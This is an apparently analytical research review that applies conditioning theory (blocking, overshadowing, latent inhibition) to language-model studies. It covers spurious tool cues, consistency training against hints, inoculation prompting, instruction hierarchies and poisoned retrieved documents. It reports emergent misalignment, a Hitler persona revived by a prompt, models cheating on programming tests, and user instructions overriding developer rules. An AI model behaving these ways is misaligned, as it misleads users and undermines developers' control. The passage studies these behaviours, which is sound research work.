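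Developers can accidentally train a model to follow a cue. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain that post-training combines many separate datasets, and that a model may treat the style of one dataset as a signal for the behavior it teaches. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Developers also deliberately train models to favor some cues over others, for example to rank developer instructions above user messages or to resist misleading documents.

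### Choosing a tool from a tag

*Spurious Tool Use* tests whether an agent can learn to choose tools based on an irrelevant cue. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from running Python code. They added a tag or formatting instruction to every factual question and rewarded only correct final answers. They then gave the agent math problems with and without the same cue. The table shows how often it searched the web.

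| Cue during training | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

In agents trained without a cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by less than two percentage points. Code-like cues on the math problems didn't produce a comparable increase in Python use on factual questions. The researchers link this to competence, because the agent improved greatly on factual questions during training but hardly at all on math. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions increased searches on math problems by at most 3.5 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

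Using the instruction about answer tags, the researchers also varied the share of cued training examples that were factual questions. The figures are percentage-point increases in the search rate.

| Test problems | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 21.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The sharp drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, though it could be elsewhere for other cues or with longer training. The content of a factual question also signaled that a search would help, so the agent had two redundant cues, the tag and the content. At 100%, an error-driven learner could split the credit between them. Below 100%, the content was the better predictor, and a delta rule would eventually reduce the tag's strength to zero. The effects at 80% and 90% may therefore reflect short training, since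 the 30 training steps covered the 1,000 examples only about twice.

To find out whether the tag overshadowed the content, an experimenter would have to train agents with and without the tag, then compare how often they search on untagged factual questions. *Spurious Tool Use* reports search rates only for math problems.

This also makes its remedy harder to interpret. The researchers added a tool-necessity reward and used GPT-5 Nano to judge whether the question required each tool call. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each unnecessary call lost 0.5 points. With this reward, searches on cued math problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on those problems was higher than without it. But an agent that rarely searched for anything would produce the same result, so we can't tell whether the trained agent learned to choose tools by need.

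### Consistency training weakens right and wrong hints alike

Models often change their answers when given an unsupported hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with and without the hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of this training on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

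| Method | What training tries to keep the same |
|---|---|
| BCT (bias-augmented) | The written answer |
| ACT (activation) | The model's internal activations |
| AttCT (attention) | How each attention head distributes its attention over the question |
| RMCT (rate-matching) | How often sampled answers choose the hinted letter |

One study used four methods (BCT, RMCT, ACT and AttCT) to train models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions with a hint before each question. On Gemma, BCT and RMCT removed at least three quarters of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints of this kind, while ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of this tendency and BCT removed the least. All four methods worked less well on five other kinds of hint, such as a planted earlier answer.

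Some of Gemma's apparent resistance to hints came from changes that had little to do with hints. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that contained no hint, and a preference for D makes a model look resistant to hints for other letters. As a control, Gemma was fine-tuned on its own answers to questions without hints, which reduced hint-following two thirds as much as BCT did. The same control made Llama follow hints more.

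Training reduced the influence of hints that named the right answer about as much as that of hints that named a wrong one. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that a model answered wrongly without a hint, adding a hint for either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. The drop for right hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

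The training gave the models little reason to treat correct hints differently from wrong ones. Each method's objective rewards ignoring the hint, and only 239 of the 1,213 hints (20%) were correct, less than the 25% expected from random hints with four options. A model would also find it hard to be selective on a question it can't answer, because it would have to recognize the correct option once the hint pointed to it.

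By analogy with Mackintosh's theory, a model that learns to attend less to hints because they predict answers poorly should attend less to every hint, whichever option it names. Gemma's attention is consistent with this. On questions that ACT and AttCT corrected, the attention heads that read the hint attended to it about a fifth less. This evidence is correlational, and ACT and AttCT train the model directly to disregard the hint, whereas an animal has to discover that a cue is a poor predictor.

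Gupta and colleagues also tried two versions of BCT whose training targets depended on whether the hint was right. Both versions preserved more of the influence of right hints, but also more of the influence of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach from another group, which used reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time, always rewarding the model for the correct answer. Those models still performed well when the hint was right.

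### The effect depends on where the hint appears

Gupta and colleagues placed hints at four positions: before the question, just before the answer options, just after them and at the end of the prompt. The training usually worked well at the first two positions and much less well at the last two. When the hint came at the end, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints, and BCT made Llama follow them more than before. The effect of RMCT on Llama depended least on position.

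When the researchers compared only hints that had originally been about equally effective, ACT on Llama removed 82% of the tendency to follow hints placed before the options, but 17% for hints placed after them. The difference therefore wasn't simply due to later hints being stronger. Training BCT with hints at all four positions extended its effect to the end of the prompt in both models, but it still reduced the influence of correct hints and, on Llama, halved BCT's effect at the original position. A test that uses only incorrect hints at the trained position would miss both the weaker effect at other positions and the reduced influence of correct hints.

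To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers used a small group of attention heads already known to carry hints to the answer. They replaced these heads' activity with their activity on the same prompt without the hint. This corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The original heads were therefore still carrying hints to the answer, although most of these errors involved kinds of hint that were not in the training.

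For ACT and AttCT, the main changes were in the layers before these heads. Copying the attention weights from one block of earlier layers into the original model reproduced 49–73% of the corrections, while copying those from later layers reproduced at most 8%. These methods apparently reduce the signal that reaches the heads but leave the heads working.

### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning can teach a model an unwanted trait along with a useful one. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish math answers written in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed,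 but still often used capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a misleading feature. They trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, then reversed this relation in the test. Telling the model during training that ambiance reviews had higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading feature. Instructions that mentioned food or shoe size instead did much worse.

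In conditioning terms, we can treat the instruction as cue A, the ordinary prompt as cue B and the trait as the outcome. Blocking is a closer match than overshadowing because overshadowing starts with two untrained cues, whereas "You always speak in Spanish" already makes a model speak Spanish. The instruction therefore resembles Kamin's noise after the noise-alone trials.

An equation that Wichers and colleagues derived supports this comparison. In simplified form, the change in the trait when the instruction is absent is:

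change = k × (level in the training data − level the instruction already produces)

The term in brackets resembles the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner model. The constant k measures how much of what the model learns with the training prompt carries over to the ordinary prompt. Suppose every training answer is in Spanish and the model never uses Spanish beforehand. With invented values for the other quantities, the equation gives:

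| Addition to the training prompt | Spanish it already produces | k | Spanish later, without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Unrelated sentence | 0% | 0.8 | 80% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 90% | 0.8 | 8% |

The instruction has a blocking index of 1 − 8/80 = 0.90 relative to the unrelated sentence. This equals the level of Spanish the instruction already produced, just as the Rescorla-Wagner index equals A's strength after phase 1. The drop from 100% to 80% has a different cause, which is that any fixed addition to the training prompt makes it differ from the test prompt.

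### What the controls show

The closest experiment to a blocking design used names instead of instructions. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of these names in every prompt. Training with Bob reduced later Spanish answers about as much as training with an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. Because the model had learned both associations during the experiment, this is good evidence that an earlier association can reduce later learning, though Alice had a weaker effect on capitals.

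Other controls show that the content of the instruction matters. Tan and colleagues used inoculation against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. A prompt that described the coding errors prevented most of this. A similar placebo prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

If the equation is right, instructions that produce more of the trait before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two in four settings. In a fifth, the instructions reduced cheating on programming tests even though none had made the model cheat before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that many inoculation prompts fail to produce the trait before training. Overshadowing may explain better than blocking how such instructions can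 still protect. If the model associates the trait with a relevant instruction faster than with the rest of the prompt, the instruction could gain most of the associative strength even if it started with none.

### Context dependence as a rival explanation

A model may learn to show a trait only when the training prompt is present. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* calls this conditionalization and tests for it by repeating seven earlier setups. In several of them, an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey, suppressed some traits, occasionally as much as an inoculation prompt did. Inoculation prompts also often suppressed traits the researchers wanted to keep. Using thousands of rephrasings instead of one fixed prompt restored the wanted traits but usually also brought back some of the unwanted ones.

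Adding irrelevant sentences to the training prompt has the same design as an overshadowing experiment. The model trains on the ordinary prompt together with a new cue, then shows less of the trait when given the ordinary prompt alone. But changing the prompt between training and testing can have the same effect. In the insecure-code setup, training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. In the Spanish and capitals setup, however, irrelevant sentences strengthened the traits. Most results also come from a single run per condition.

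A trait that training suppresses can return when the prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. The model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when given the formatting instruction from the training questions. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data as an inoculation prompt reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. When the researchers restored that prompt, the rate approached 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it.

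Blocking and context dependence both predict that the original instruction will restore the trait, because a blocking cue keeps its control over the response. The trait's return therefore doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The effect of the opposite instruction suggests that the model responds partly to wording. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity between the model's internal states predicts a trait's return better than similarity between the texts.

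A better test of the explanations is whether any protection remains when the instruction is present. If the model had learned the trait normally but showed it only with the instruction, restoring the instruction should remove all the protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that some protection remained even with the instruction. At least for that trait, this favors reduced learning over pure context dependence.

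The Alice and Bob experiment could provide a cleaner test if it included a third name that the model has seen equally often in ordinary English answers. The experimenter would fine-tune two copies of the model on the same Spanish answers, one with Bob and one with the neutral name, then test both without a name. Both copies would face the same change of prompt, so less Spanish from the copy trained with Bob would be evidence of blocking. A third copy, trained without any name, would show how much the neutral name reduced learning by itself. That reduction could reflect either overshadowing or the change of prompt. Testing the third copy with an unfamiliar name would help separate the two, because any drop in Spanish there could come only from the change of prompt.

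## How do developer instructions and user messages compete?

Companies train chat models to rank instructions by source, so that a developer's instruction prevails over a user's conflicting request. Researchers have tested this ranking many times, almost always with instructions that disagree. Cue competition would appear between instructions that agree, and nobody seems to have tested for it there. The existing evaluations are still useful because they show how much a model's compliance depends on an instruction's role, position and age, which any test of cue competition has to rule out as explanations.

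### Roles, ranks and published rules

A chat prompt is a series of messages, each with a role. The developer writes the system message, which is called the developer message in some models. The user writes the user messages, the model's replies have the assistant role, and tool messages contain output from search engines and other software. A chat template joins the messages into one text, with markers that show where each message starts and which role it has. These markers are part of the context like any other text, and the model learns what the roles mean through training.

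In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed that when instructions conflict, models should follow the higher-ranked one, with system messages ranked above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. They trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts, first by having it imitate good answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Bolliger and Jäger (2026) recount in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*.

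OpenAI's published Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists root, system, developer and user among the levels in the December 2025 version. Within a level, an earlier version ranked explicit instructions above implicit ones, and then later instructions above earlier ones, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model that follows the latest of several user messages may therefore be applying a trained rule, not showing a recency effect in the psychological sense.

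These rankings matter only when developer and user instructions conflict. When both ask for the same thing, the model can do it, and the ranking doesn't determine how much each request contributes to the response.

### How well models follow the ranking

Four evaluations compare models' performance with and without conflicting instructions. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models writing tasks with opposite constraints, such as capital letters in the system message and lowercase in the user message. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used nine tasks, including formatting, translation and guarding a password. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) generated 499 conflicts between developers and users over matters such as permitted topics, disclosure and tool use. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 41 pairs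 of opposite constraints and tested each pair both ways around.

| Evaluation | Models | Score without a conflict | Score with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Control Illusion* | 6 | 75–91% | 10–46% |
| *IHEval* | 13 (scores here for 6) | 86–92% | 14–70% |
| *IH-Benchmark*, developer against user | 32 configurations | 97% on average | 85% on average |
| *How Language Models Choose Sides* | 8 | 94% or more | 10–96% |

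The models scored high when there was no conflict, so they could follow the instructions. Newer models generally resolve conflicts better, although the tasks differ too much to compare directly. GPT-4o averaged 41% in *Control Illusion*. On the developer-user conflicts in *IH-Benchmark*, GPT 5.4 scored 98%, Claude Opus 4.6 93%, and Qwen 3 235B only 60%. Scores also depended on the rule. The 32 configurations kept to a permitted topic 97% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53% of the time.

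### Role or position?

The system message comes before the user's message, so a model may follow a developer's instruction because of its position rather than its role. To separate the two effects, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested both instructions in a single user message. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than when it came first in the user message. Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often in the system message. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference, probably because its chat template has no system role and puts the developer's text into the user's message.

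Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models the same instructions in different roles and positions, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72–95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was 23–63%.

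They also put a developer's line first, in the system message, and a conflicting line in a later message. Qwen 3 models followed the developer's line 6–17% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 models followed it 12–42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by role, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. That training probably contributed to the higher rates, but the model families also differ in their chat formats and in many other ways.

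In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the developer's line less often when it was in the system message than when the same text opened the conversation as a labeled user message. The system role itself may not be the cause, because the system message in these tasks also contained the tool descriptions.

### Why these are tests of conflict

Like the results from the earlier conflicts, these show which request the model follows, not whether that request weakens the other's effect. Adding a matching request doesn't reveal competition either. Suppose the developer and the user both ask for a numbered list, and each request alone produces one 90% of the time, while the two together do so 99% of the time. Two requests that worked independently would give the same result, since both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A test of competition therefore has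 to remove one of two matching requests.

Two of the studies used prompts in which some instructions agreed, but neither removed one of two agreeing constraints. In some of Laddha and colleagues' prompts, several sources agreed while others asked for something else, so the results also reflect conflict. In one condition, Geng and colleagues stated the writing task in both the developer and user messages, but the formatting constraints still conflicted. Compared with stating the task only in the user message, stating it in both lowered GPT-4o's compliance with the developer's constraint from 47% to 31% but raised GPT-4o mini's from 43% to 54%.

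### Overshadowing: two requests for the same format

Suppose the developer and the user both ask for numbered lists, the model gives five answers in that form, and the user's request then stops applying. If the requests compete, the developer's request should now be less effective than if the user had never asked for lists.

Testing this requires the user's request to stay in the conversation but stop applying. If the request were deleted, the prompt would be the same as one that never contained it, provided that the earlier answers were also the same. Instead, after the fifth answer, the user could write, "My style request no longer applies. Please follow any other instructions you have." In the control, the user's original request is for British spelling. The experimenter writes the five answers in advance, with lists and British spelling in both versions, so that only the user's first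 request differs.

Training has already taught the model to follow both requests for lists before the conversation starts. Suppose each request has a strength of 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.3. Together they predict 1.8, but the outcome is only 1, so the prediction error is negative and both lose strength. Under a delta rule, the developer's request falls to 0.50 after five answers, compared with 0.95 in the control, which gives an index of 0.47. Psychologists call this loss overexpectation, and it results from the same summed error as overshadowing. A Hebbian rule or a single softmax lookup predicts no loss.

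There is no direct evidence either way. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that reminders bring a model's behavior closer to its original instructions, so repeating an instruction seems to help while both statements apply. The paper doesn't show what happens when one stops applying. Withdrawing a request also doesn't always work. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B still obeyed withdrawn constraints on 11% of later turns. If the user's withdrawn request still produces some lists, those lists could hide a drop in the effect of the developer's instruction.

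A model might also write fewer lists because it interprets the withdrawal as applying to the developer's identical request too. The experimenter can test this by varying the number of list answers before the withdrawal and filling the remaining turns with unrelated conversation. A misunderstanding should reduce lists by about the same amount after no list answers as after five. The delta rule instead predicts an index of 0 after none, 0.29 after one, 0.40 after two and 0.47 after five.

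If only the user's request loses strength, the model's training to prioritize developer instructions could also explain the loss. To check, the experimenter can withdraw the developer's request instead and test the user's. Because this also changes whether the tested request came first, another version should put both requests in one user message, in both orders. If a loss appears in every version, neither rank nor position can easily explain it. The requested format should be one that the model follows only part of the time, so that a loss can be detected.

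### Instructions against examples

A model's earlier replies can act as examples of how to behave. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested how strongly such examples influence a model when they contradict an instruction. A user first asked for a certain kind of answer throughout the conversation. The researchers then inserted up to 50 turns in which the assistant did something else, and checked whether the model's next answer followed the instruction or the examples. Some instructions required the same words every time, and others required varied answers, such as translations or code.

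| Model | Followed the instruction: fixed words | Followed the instruction: varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of 13 models | 27% | 43% |

Each figure is an average over conversations of different lengths. Follow-up tests on three models suggested that instructions lasted longer when the answers varied, whether or not the model had to engage with the question. Written reasoning also helped, raising Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68% on fixed words and GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92% on varied answers.

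A single conflicting turn can make models less likely to obey the system message. On a formatting task in *IHEval*, models obeyed it 80% of the time when an earlier turn agreed with it. Compliance fell to 69% and then 60% as more of the earlier turn conflicted with the system message, and to 18% when the current user message conflicted with it. When the formatting rule was in the current user message instead, a conflicting earlier turn made little difference, and models followed the rule 84% of the time.

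Examples that agree with an instruction seem to help models follow it. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) gave spoken-dialogue models conversations in which the earlier replies followed the user's constraints. The models' adherence stayed steady or improved in longer tasks, possibly because they could imitate those replies. Blocking could go unnoticed in this situation, because the models may be relying mostly on the examples.

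### Blocking: examples first, then an instruction

Camassa and Shiller's experiment doesn't test blocking, because the instruction came first and the examples contradicted it. A blocking test needs the examples first, followed by an instruction that agrees with them. The model already learned in training what a familiar instruction such as "end with a summary" means, so twenty examples can't block it from learning that. An invented name for a style would work better, because the model would have to learn what the name means from the context.

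| Turns | User's request | Blocking conversation | Control conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | None | Answers end with a summary | Answers end with a proverb |
| 21–25 | "Tarvo style, please" | Answers end with a summary | Answers end with a summary |
| 26–35 | None | Answers end with neither | Answers end with neither |
| 36 | "Tarvo style, please" | ? | ? |

In the blocking conversation, the summaries began long before anyone mentioned tarvo style, so the phrase adds no information on turns 21–25. The change on turn 26 removes the influence of the earlier habit, much as Kamin did by testing the light without the noise.

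We can treat the conversation as cue A and the request as cue B. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 predicts a summary on turn 36 with a strength of 0.03 in the blocking conversation and 0.51 in the control, which gives a blocking index of 0.94. Causal inference also predicts a weaker response after blocking, because "tarvo" could refer either to the summary or to something else the answers have in common.

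If the model looks up similar turns, the response should instead be stronger in the blocking conversation. If each turn with the request has ten times the weight of one without it, the prediction is 0.88 in the blocking conversation and 0.63 in the control, because the blocking conversation contains 20 more answers with summaries. The greater number of examples therefore can't explain a weaker response in the blocking conversation.

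The request has the same role, position and wording in both conversations, and the experimenter can make the answers equally long. To check whether a model obeys any user request, the experimenter can replace "Tarvo style, please" on turn 36 with "End with a summary, please". A model trained to obey users should comply in both conversations. If it does, and compliance differs between the conversations only for the invented request, the gap comes from weaker learning of what "tarvo" meant rather than weaker obedience. Repeating the test with the request in a developer message would show whether the message's rank changes the size of the gap.

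### Latent inhibition: a rule that hasn't applied for thirty turns

Suppose a developer's first message contains a rule about invoices, but the user doesn't mention an invoice until turn 31. If the model then ignores the rule, it may be because the rule is now far back in the conversation, or because the model doesn't recognize that the rule applies. Latent inhibition is another possible explanation, but a less ordinary one.

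Instructions lose influence over time even when they remain relevant. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) started 50-turn conversations with 11 models by giving each model one constraint that applied at every turn. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. When the user replaced the constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level, even late in the conversation. The age of an instruction therefore seems to matter more than the length of the conversation.

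The models' own mistakes may contribute to the decline, since each answer that breaks a constraint becomes an example for the next. That could explain why the models in *Audio MultiChallenge*, whose earlier replies were all correct, didn't show the same decline. *Drift No More?* found that drift from the original instructions levels off, so the decline may level off too.

The closest test of a rule that goes unused is *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, a user mentions putting a cello in a taxi's trunk, talks about other things and then says they have arrived. A helpful model should remind them about the cello. When asked directly, GPT-4o could say where such objects were at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. But it gave the needed reminder unprompted in over 90% of cases in the shortest conversations and under 40% in the longest.

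So the information was still available, but the model didn't act on it. When the user also explicitly asked for a reminder, GPT-4.1's success rate in scenarios like the cello one rose from 57% to 100% in the shorter conversations, and from 31% to 81% at 40,000 tokens.

A competing task can have a similar effect. When the final message contained another request, GPT-4o's success across all scenarios fell from 63% to 22%. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) found that compliance with formatting instructions fell by 2–21% when models also had to solve a problem, even without a long delay. A test of latent inhibition should therefore keep the final message short and identical in every condition.

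None of this shows that earlier irrelevance weakened an instruction. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) includes an especially relevant test, where a rule for one kind of support ticket goes unused for a dozen turns before a question depends on it. To isolate the effect of irrelevance, it would still need a comparison in which the rule was equally old but had not been irrelevant. A version in which the model used the rule during those turns wouldn't be a fair comparison, because each use would provide an example of how to follow it.

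A better approach is to vary how often the rule is stated. In one conversation, the developer states the invoice rule ten times, every third turn from turn 1 to turn 28, although no invoice appears during those turns. In the control, the first nine statements give an unrelated rule that also doesn't apply, and only the statement at turn 28 gives the invoice rule. Both conversations therefore have the same length and state the invoice rule equally recently. The model should follow the invoice rule more often after ten statements than after one if repetition works as a reminder, and less often if latent inhibition occurs.

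Latent inhibition strictly means slower learning, so failing to apply a known rule on turn 31 wouldn't be enough to show it. The rule could be "Use tarvo style for invoices", with "tarvo" undefined until the first invoice. The experimenter would then add correct answers to invoice messages one at a time and count how many the model needs before it uses the style by itself. As in the earlier Pearce-Hall example, stating the rule ten times without consequence would leave almost no attention for learning from the first correct answer, while stating it once would leave half.

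Position and length are equal in this comparison, and trained priority shouldn't matter because no other instruction conflicts with the rule. Putting the statements in user messages instead would test whether priority matters. Averaging remains a possible explanation, since the model has read more statements of the rule alongside answers that don't use the style. To reduce this problem, the experimenter can introduce another new style for invoices after the same history, without mentioning tarvo. If the model is equally slow to learn that style, the history has made it slower to change how it answers in general, not just when the rule is familiar.

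## How do retrieved documents compete with one another?

Many applications search the web or a database and add the documents they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. These documents may agree, contradict each other or be irrelevant to the question. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Rescorla-Wagner model to explain how language models use such mixtures. Its experiments show that one bad document can make a response much worse, but neither its equation nor its experimental design tests for cue competition.

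### One false document among twenty

Wang and colleagues collected 7,607 questions and about 45,000 short text segments. Some segments helped to answer a question accurately, while others contained fake news, hate speech, private information or factual errors. In the main experiment, each prompt had 20 segments, of which zero to 19 were bad. The researchers rotated the segments through every position, so a preference for early or late text can't explain the results. GPT-4o scored each answer for agreement with a reference answer and for the absence of bad material, and the two scores were averaged to measure response quality.

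GPT-4o's response quality fell by 23% when one piece of fake news was added to twenty accurate segments. The table shows results for other models, including results from a programming task in which some of the code in the prompt contained bugs.

| Model | No bad segments | 5% bad | 10% bad | 50% bad | 95% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 52.5 |
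| Llama-3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, programming | 100 | 90 | 83 | 65 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 97 | 95 | 85 | 87 | 76 |

Wang and colleagues describe a common pattern of a sharp early drop followed by a plateau. Llama-3.2 fits this pattern well, since seven of the eight points it lost came at the first step. GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't, because it lost another 27 points between 50% and 95%.

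The researchers also developed RW-Steering, a fine-tuning method that teaches a model to judge each segment in writing before it answers. The training includes extra examples with at most three bad segments, since a model may miss a few. Their best fine-tuned model improved on its original scores by an average of 39.8%. Qwen2's average over all 20 proportions rose from 55.8 to 76.2 points, and its quality stayed nearly constant however many segments were bad. The method is useful, but it would work just as well if the Rescorla-Wagner explanation were wrong.

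### Problems with the adapted equation

In the adaptation, V is no longer a cue's associative strength. It is the probability that the model bases its output on one type of context, such as accurate or false segments. Adding a segment of that type changes V as follows:

ΔV = αβ(1 − V − γ × sum of the other types' shares)

The new constant γ sets how much the other types count, and the standard Rescorla-Wagner model corresponds to a γ of 1. Wang and colleagues assume that the shares add up to 1, so the other types' shares add up to 1 − V. Substituting this gives:

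ΔV = αβ(1 − γ)(1 − V)

The preprint makes an algebraic error by dividing by (1 − γ) when it should multiply. When γ is 0.9, this gives a factor of 10 instead of 0.1. At the standard value of 1, the correct update is zero because shares that add up to 1 leave no prediction error, but the printed formula divides by zero.

The mistake has little effect on the predicted curves, because the researchers estimated the coefficients from the models' behavior, and any constant in front of (1 − V) gives a curve of the same general shape. But the fitted equation lacks the feature that produces blocking. Each type's gain depends only on its own share, as in the separate-error rule described earlier, for which the blocking index is zero, so a good fit is not evidence for the summed error.

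Output shares also behave differently from associative strengths. If an animal learns about a noise and a light separately, each can predict a shock with a strength near 1. Output shares must add up to 1, so a rise in one necessarily lowers the total of the others.

The equation also gives two different answers for the same prompt. Suppose each added segment closes 10% of the gap between its type's share and 1. Starting with 20 accurate segments and replacing ten with false ones gives false material a share of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Starting with 20 false segments and replacing ten with accurate ones gives false material a share of 0.35. Both routes end with ten segments of each type, and the researchers averaged over the segments' positions. Using different coefficients for the two types doesn't remove the discrepancy, because one route always produces a curve that flattens and the other a curve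 that steepens.

*Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, a later article by members of the same group, returns to the standard equation without γ. It attributes the influence of rare text to high salience (a large α) and a large prediction error. If V still stood for shares that add up to 1, this equation would predict no change. The article acknowledges that no full computational model of the process exists yet.

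### Diminishing returns without learning

Suppose each false segment has a 30% chance of getting into the answer, regardless of what else is in the prompt. The chance that at least one gets in is 0.30 with one false segment, 0.51 with two and 0.66 with three. The adapted equation gives the same values if each segment closes 30% of the gap, yet here the segments don't affect each other. Each additional segment raises the chance by less only because some of the answers it gets into already contain another false segment.

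A weighted average gives a similar curve. If a false segment has five times the weight of an accurate one, one false segment among 20 has 5/24 of the total weight, or 0.21, and ten have 0.83. Unlike the adapted equation, this average depends only on what is in the prompt.

The materials also make a plateau likely. For each fake-news item, the researchers generated three accurate segments and two rewordings of the false statement. They could expand such sets with more rewordings and different source labels, so a second false segment might add no new information. The scoring also contributes, because an answer can fail by repeating bad material only once the first bad segment is present.

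None of these explanations requires a special sensitivity to rare information, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate them from blocking. Unlike the cues in a blocking experiment, accurate and false segments support different answers, and adding one means removing the other. The experiment also didn't test whether a document has less influence because an earlier one already supported the same answer.

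### How irrelevant text weakens an answer

A document can harm a model's answer without offering a rival one. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied how text unrelated to the question affects five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They measured changes in the correct word's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The table gives their example for "The capital of Germany is".

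| Text placed before the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" against an unaffected word to about a tenth. In this example, a sentence about computers lowered the score nearly as much as a false statement about Germany.

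The researchers traced the effect through the models and found that the information associated with "Germany" remained essentially unchanged. Some attention heads, which the researchers call parroting heads, copied words such as "computers" to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. Another small group, the intrusion heads, shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text. Their output then favored words from that text more and "Berlin" less.

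Most of the loss arose because the intrusion heads passed on less information from the question. The irrelevant text didn't directly reduce support for "Berlin". Copying doesn't seem to cause the shift away from the question, since removing the parroting heads' measured contribution to the intrusion heads' queries barely changed where the intrusion heads attended.

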